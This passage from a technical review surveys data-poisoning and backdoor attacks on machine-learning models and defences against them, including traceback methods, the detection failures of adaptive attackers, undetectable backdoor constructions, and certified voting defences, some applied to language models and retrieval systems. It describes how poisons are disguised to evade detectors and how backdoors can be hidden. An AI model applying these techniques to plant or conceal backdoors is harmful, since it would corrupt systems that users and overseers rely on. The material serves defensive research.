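Shan and colleagues gave adaptive attackers the training data, the model's architecture and settings, and the function that computes the gradients for clustering. The attackers could also change each input value by up to 10% of its range. Some moved the poisons' gradients towards those of clean examples. Others added altered clean examples to fill the space between the two groups, or tried to split the poisons into separate clusters.

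The next table shows the most strongly disguised version of the attack that still worked, the largest set of added examples with which the attack still worked, and the split that reduced recall the most. "Trojan" is a face-recognition backdoor with an optimised trigger.

| Attack and countermeasure | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, none | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Trojan, disguised poisons | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
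| Trojan, 10,000 added clean examples | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Trojan, split poisons | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope, none | 86.1% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope, disguised poisons | 8.7% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope, 10 added clean examples | 13.1% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

Disguising the poisons or adding clean examples weakened the attacks long before it caused errors in the traceback. With stronger disguises, the attacks stopped working. This is better evidence than exists for most filters, because it measures how much of the attack's success the attacker gives up to make the poisons look clean.

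The split Trojan attack, by contrast, kept nearly all its strength but failed to evade detection because the attacker could push the two groups of poisons only so far apart. Shan and colleagues think the poisons' shared trigger and goal limited the separation. They also put two different triggers in the same input, but clustering still grouped the poisons together, and precision and recall stayed above 98.4%.

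The removal test could fail if an attacker splits the poisons across clusters into two groups that can each cause the bad prediction alone. Removing either group leaves the other in the data, so the loss might not rise and the defender would mark both as benign. The method is especially vulnerable to this because it tests every cluster against the full original dataset, even after setting other clusters aside. It therefore depends on clustering that keeps redundant poisons together.

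The attackers' objective was also stricter than necessary, because they disguised each poison by moving it towards its nearest clean example when they only needed to cause a clustering error. Optimizing directly for such errors might have kept more of the attack's strength. Shan and colleagues did test larger attacks, with up to half the data poisoned, and precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

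The tests also did not cover the risk that an attacker could craft a bad prediction that makes the traceback blame an innocent supplier. In all of them, the method correctly recognised ordinary mistakes and adversarial examples as unrelated to poisoning, but those inputs had not been designed to incriminate anyone.

### What the defender needs and the attacker must hide

*TraceGuard* describes a filter for paired images and text that is meant to detect the poisons' collective effect before training. The filter measures signs of a shared attack in the data, without computing the victim model's gradients. These signs include phrases that recur across very different images, and similar images paired with unrelated text. The filter first selects examples that rank as suspicious on several of these measures, then refines the selection using phrases the examples share.

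| Method | What the defender needs | What the attacker must hide | Adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' change in influence | One bad prediction, the final model, retraining | A fall in influence across most alterations | None reported |
| Shan and colleagues' group removal | One bad prediction, the final model, fine-tuning for each cluster | The poisons' separate cluster, or the attack's dependence on it | Detection held up while most attacks weakened |
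| *TraceGuard*'s shared patterns | Public image and text encoders | Repeated phrases and mismatches between images and text | Some detection failures |

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples on average. The remaining attack effect was at most 1% in 13 configurations. Its reasoning about influence seems sound, since a small set of poisons can't change a model without a strong combined effect. But the paper acknowledges that its derivation doesn't guarantee that this effect will produce repeated phrases or mismatched neighbours. The filter also failed against some attackers who knew how it worked.

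### Secret randomness, checkpoints and repeated scoring

A defender can make some choices at random after receiving the data, so the attacker can't know them in advance. To save time on large models, Shan and colleagues clustered the examples using a random 1% of the final layer's weights, and found no visible difference in accuracy from using 10%. This suggests that keeping the selection secret would add little security. If almost any small sample of weights contains the same information, poisons that look clean across the whole layer will probably look clean in the sample too.

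The random labels and alterations in Δ-Influence raise the same question. An attacker who knows the possible choices can simulate many of them and design poisons that evade detection on average, as attackers already do for the random seed of a training run. Keeping the choices secret should stop an attacker who relies on one particular draw, but neither paper compares attackers who know the random choices with attackers who don't. Hammoudeh and Lowd's attacker knew the victim's random initial parameters when choosing backdoor pictures, yet GAS ranked the poisons well, so keeping those parameters secret could not have added much in that test.

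Checkpoints from the whole training run helped GAS find naive poisons, but Δ-Influence and Poison Forensics use only the final model. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) tracks how individual training examples affect the parameters over time. That could force an attacker to disguise poisons throughout training, but the defender has to start recording before anyone has seen a bad prediction.

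Scoring the data against several bad predictions can also help. In Li and colleagues' tests on Imagenette, the precision of Δ-Influence against the patch backdoor rose from 49.0% with one affected test image to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten. Against the faint pattern, it rose only from 25.8% with one image to 28.7% with ten. When ordinary EK-FAC used ten images and kept only examples that scored highly across them, its precision on the patch backdoor was 48.9%, about the same as Δ-Influence with one. Some of the benefit of Δ-Influence may therefore come from repeating the measurement, regardless of what the defender changes each time. A defender can't use several bad predictions against a clean-label attack on a single target, because the attack produces only one.

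### Tracing clients and retrieved texts

The defender doesn't need clustering to find groups if the data already come in groups. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send in parameter updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from a misclassified input and identifies the clients responsible. The 2024 version of the paper reports that the method worked against adaptive attacks and gives a theoretical argument for its security under a formal definition of poisoning. It leaves open whether an attacker could craft a misclassified input to mislead the traceback, a risk similar to the false accusations that worried Shan and colleagues.

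*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies the idea to language models that look up documents before answering. Its adaptive attackers added instructions to the poisoned documents to mislead the traceback, or inserted the correct answer between parts of the malicious text. The method still distinguished poisoned from clean documents accurately. This is easier than tracing training data, because the defender can inspect the documents the model retrieved for the bad answer.

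### When deleting more doesn't help

Methods that delete data can find many poisoned examples and still leave the attack working. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made the model give the attacker's label to 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen class. Dey and Islam tested each filter by retraining the model on the examples it kept.

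Dey and Islam's preferred filter compares each picture with the average picture of each class. On two of the four pairs of classes they tried, an established method for finding wrong labels ranked the poisons better than this filter did. But when the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the attack's success was 2.6 times as high with the established method as with the filter. Beyond a certain point, catching more poisons did not reduce the attack's success any further. The filter performed best against ordinary attacks but was the first to fail against an attacker who knew the defence. That attacker could only choose which labels to change, so Dey and Islam say a stronger one might do more damage.

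They also found that checking whether similar pictures had the same label worked barely better than chance with representations from the poisoned model (AUC 0.546), but very well with those from a public image model that had not been trained on the labels (AUC 0.967). Δ-Influence and Poison Forensics both compute gradients in the poisoned model. Starting from a bad prediction may compensate for this, but nobody seems to have tested either method on FLIP.

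A model trained entirely on clean labels still classified 6.1% of dog pictures with the trigger as cats. If a defender investigated one of those pictures, deleting every poisoned example would not correct the prediction. A procedure like FIT's, which keeps deleting data until the prediction changes, would then start removing the clean examples that support the wrong prediction.

Deleting clean data can also be part of an attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attacker who hides a trigger in the training data and later asks the model's owner to delete certain examples, which can be clean. Removing them strengthens the backdoor. Δ-Influence deleted thousands of clean images in most of its tests, and an attacker who could predict which images it would delete might try to exploit that.

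## What can be proved about undetectable poisons and certified defences

A detector can work only if poisons differ from clean data in a way it measures. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nothing guarantees such a difference, because a trigger can be an ordinary feature of the data. Certified defences avoid this problem by limiting what a small number of poisons can do, whether or not they are detected.

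### A backdoor made of hats

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" for any picture with a hat in it. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so a defender who knows nothing about the attack has no more reason to delete it than any other unusual cat picture.

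The attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 model predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. An attribution method may correctly find that pictures of deer caused the "deer" prediction, but their influence doesn't show whether anyone planted them.

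This is an argument from examples, not an impossibility theorem. It applies to a defender who has no information about the attack or the clean data. Every defence adds an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Clustering assumes that poisons have representations separate from those of clean data, which Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch were designed to prevent. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisons don't help the model classify clean data.

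Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, seem to contradict Khaddaj and colleagues. They claim to prove that effective poisoning is always detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. But they assume that the data source was clean at some point, which gives the defender something to compare with. They also guarantee only that an efficient test can tell better than chance whether the source has since been poisoned, not which examples to delete. In their experiments on CIFAR and GTSRB, the test's error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of those of a leading detector.

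### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the attack's success. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when k training examples have it. The output measures how strongly the model favours an example's label. The strength of the feature is:

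s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each extra picture helps the model recognise the breed, whereas grass is a weak feature. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training examples.

The reasoning is that a trigger should have little effect without poisons and a large effect with all of them, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the detector measures strength at only one point, which depends on how much of the data it uses to train each model.

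To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, usually each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear model to predict a network's output on each example, given which other examples were in its training set. The weight for each pair of examples estimates how much including one raises the output on the other. This form of data attribution relies on retraining instead of gradients.

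Poisons raise the model's output on each other, so the detector looks for the group whose effect on its own members most exceeds its effect on everything else. It needs no target and can work even if no single poison stands out. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds by a large enough margin and the weights are accurate enough, the poisons score highest on this measure among groups of their size. Finding that group exactly is NP-hard, so they use an approximate search, which the proof doesn't cover. They run it from many random starting points and delete the examples that appear most often in its solutions.

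The experiments covered eight backdoor set-ups, with poisons making up 1.5% to 10% of the data. After filtering and retraining, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was at least 83% in every case and within one percentage point of accuracy on clean pictures. The defence lowered clean accuracy by about 1.6 to 3.3 points.

One of the backdoors violated the assumption without being designed to. Poisons made up 5% of the data, so a random half of the training set contained about 1,250 of them. That was enough for the backdoor to work fully, and adding another poison changed almost nothing. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and this measure separated poisons from clean examples with an AUC of only 0.609. Training each network on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.993. An attacker could try to cause the same failure by adding more redundant poisons. The defender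 could respond with even smaller samples, but networks trained on less data would also learn the natural features less well.

An attacker could also choose a trigger that is weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the natural feature would then be the more effective backdoor, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. That doesn't seem to follow. Training on some pictures of a rare dog breed may greatly improve a model's predictions on the others, but an attacker can't easily add a breed to a picture of a truck. The detector might delete the dog pictures and leave the planted backdoor in place. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to violate their assumption.

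### Undetectable backdoors when the attacker trains the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it reverse any decision by slightly changing the application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than chance at telling whether the company trained the model honestly.

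One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that treats part of the application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's decision. A bank that can only submit applications has no practical way to find one that triggers the override, though it might notice the component if it could inspect the model.

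Another construction hides a backdoor even from someone who can inspect all the model's parameters and training data. It works for simple networks with a random first layer, where training changes only the output layer. The company draws the first layer's numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones. Adding the secret pattern to an input reverses the model's decision. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computation it uses.

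These proofs don't settle whether poisons can be undetectable. In the second construction, the company trains honestly on the data it receives and tampers only with the random numbers. The training set can be clean, so data attribution would have no poisons to find. A poisoner, by contrast, can change the data but not the random numbers, which the defender chooses.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard, because defences such as Spectral Signatures can find it. This is weak evidence, since Spectral Signatures missed most of the poisons in Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks. However, evading one detector does not show that an attack can evade every efficient detector. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that no earlier poisoning attack has a formal guarantee of this kind. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks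 on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poison can plant a backdoor in some models, but leaves provably undetectable poisoning as an open problem.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on how well poisoners can hide the rule that determines which inputs trigger a backdoor. If an attacker teaches a model this rule with 1,000 examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when learning it required solving a hard cryptographic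 problem.

The result assumes that information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels, so it doesn't cover poisons whose content the attacker has optimised. The defender also needs many labelled triggers, while a defender using attribution may have only one bad prediction. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting a backdoor, but a defender who has reconstructed the rule could search the training data for examples that satisfy it.

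### What hiding costs a poisoner

Experiments suggest that poisoners give up some strength to avoid detection, but nobody has proved that they must. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured how well a defender could recognise a backdoored model using the model itself and a small set of clean images. The detector tries to reconstruct a trigger and doesn't examine the training data. The next table shows results for a backdoor triggered by a small patch, with detectability measured as an AUC.

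| Dataset | Poisons | Attack success | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

With five poisons, the CIFAR-10 attack usually worked and was hardly detectable, so the attacker could evade this detector without losing much effectiveness. The bigger drawback for the attacker was that the backdoor became easier to remove. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired suspect models by fine-tuning them on clean images, and allowed accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points. Repair lowered accuracy by about one point for a model with 10 poisons and by nearly two for one with 2,000. On ImageNet, one clean-label attack had a detectability of 0.55 and worked 46% of the time, but repair with clean data equal to 2.5% of the training set reduced its success rate to 2%.

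One poisoning attack was designed to survive repair. It splits the trigger into pieces, puts one piece in each poisoned example, and shows several pieces at test time. The attack still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but the models were easy to recognise as backdoored. An attacker who controlled training did much better, with at least 75% success after repair and a detectability of at most 0.66.

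Lukas and Kerschbaum found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair. However, their repair method failed against most backdoors in CLIP when the defender had clean data equal to 1% of the training set. Their results don't show how easily attribution would find the poisons. Using fewer poisons could help an attacker against both defences, since FIT can miss an attack with fewer than κ poisons. Spreading the effect over many examples to lower the influence of each may instead make the finished model easier to recognise as backdoored.

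### A vote that tolerates poisons

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that doesn't try to find poisons. It has three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example can't move another to a different part.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
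3. The models vote on each test input, and the class with the most votes wins. A fixed rule breaks ties.

Adding or deleting one example changes one part, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up and narrows the lead by two. If the winning class c has n(c) votes, the prediction can't change as long as the number of additions and deletions is at most:

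ρ = ⌊(n(c) − max[n(c′) + t(c′)]) / 2⌋

The maximum is over all other classes c′, and t(c′) is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 620 votes for "bird", 300 for "dog" and 80 for other classes. If "bird" wins ties, the certificate is (620 − 300) / 2 = 160. Moving 160 votes from "bird" to "dog" would leave both with 460, and "bird" would win the tie. If "dog" wins ties, the certificate is (620 − 301) / 2, which rounds down to 159.

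These numbers count additions and deletions. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The votes therefore certify the prediction against 160 added poisons but only 80 altered ones, or 159 and 79 with the other tie-breaking rule.

The proof assumes that a single poison gives the attacker complete control over the model trained on its part, so the guarantee holds even if the poison has a low influence score or resembles clean data. The defender also doesn't need a clean copy of the data. If the data in hand are within 160 additions or deletions of the clean version, models trained on the clean version would have produced the same winning class. The guarantee doesn't depend on a secret random seed either. Levine and Feizi fix the seeds so that training on the same part always gives the same model.

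The certificate guarantees that poisons did not change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate therefore protects against a backdoor only if its trigger would fail without the poisons. For example, a tennis ball used as a trigger could still make the vote wrong if it also causes errors in models trained on clean data.

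### What the certificate costs

The next table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of additions or deletions at which half the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
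| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of parts, so a defender needs many parts to tolerate many poisons. But each model then trains on fewer examples and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, using 250 parts instead of 50 lowered both the accuracy and the certificate. Even with 50 parts, accuracy was far below the 95% that a single network reached in Lukas and Kerschbaum's experiments. A certificate of nine additions would cover their five-poison backdoor but not the 20-poison version.

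Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics card, because each model was small and trained on little data. Prediction is the greater computational burden, since it requires running all 50 models every time.

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi's version for this case split the training data into 1,000 parts and certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with an overall accuracy of 89.0%. The FLIP attack that Dey and Islam studied changed about 1,500 labels.

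*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the certificates by using each training example in several models. Much larger gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned examples. If the conjecture is true, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as little data as possible.

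An attacker who exceeds the certified number may still fail. In the example with 1,000 models, 161 added poisons could change the prediction only if each landed in a different part and switched that part's vote from "bird" to "dog". If backdooring a model takes a roughly constant number of poisons, as Souly and colleagues found, the attacker would need that many in every part they want to control.

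An attack that depends on the share of poisons is more dangerous. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the hash spreads the poisons evenly, about 10% of each part will be poisoned. Most of the models could then learn the behaviour the attacker wants, and the vote would preserve it. Spreading an attack over more examples can therefore defeat both a vote and a detector that ranks examples one by one.

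Adding a detector to a partitioning defence could also break the guarantee. If the detector scores the whole dataset before the split, one poison might change which examples it deletes, and so change many parts. Running the detector separately and deterministically within each part avoids this, but the detector then has fewer poisons to compare in each run.

### Certificates for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to models that write text. This is harder than classification because changing one token can change every token after it, and because many changes are harmless, such as a different opening word. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify both stability, which means the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity, which means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular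 harmful output.

Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with 14 votes for the winner, 4 for the runner-up and 2 for a harmful token. The winner is certain to survive four changes to the training data, but five could produce a tie with the runner-up. An attacker needs seven changes to make the harmful token win outright, with nine votes to the original winner's seven. Validity can therefore hold against more poisons than stability does.

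In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the typical test request, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. Voting among the models gave the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But running the models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made responses up to 5.9 times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the typical certificate from 249 examples to 163.

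The guarantees were much weaker for human preference data, which was divided into only 20 parts. With the best voting rule and nine changes to the data, the first token was certified as stable for 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model, and the certified part of the answer averaged about one token. Validity lasted longer, for an average of 8 to 9 tokens before the attacker could force the next token of a harmful answer. Considering 100 prompts together raised this to at least 21 tokens, because the attacker has to use the same nine changes against all of them. That guarantee covers a share of the prompts, so it protects less against an attacker who cares about only one.

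Ghitu and Wicker also tried a practical attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. It made individual models mention a chosen subject, such as a company, in up to 48.9% of responses. Voting reduced this to less than 6% in every test, likely in part because each model produced the attacker's output less than half the time, so the other models could usually outvote it. An attack that works on most of the models might survive the vote or even become more reliable.

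These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Every model in the vote starts from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in it could affect them all.
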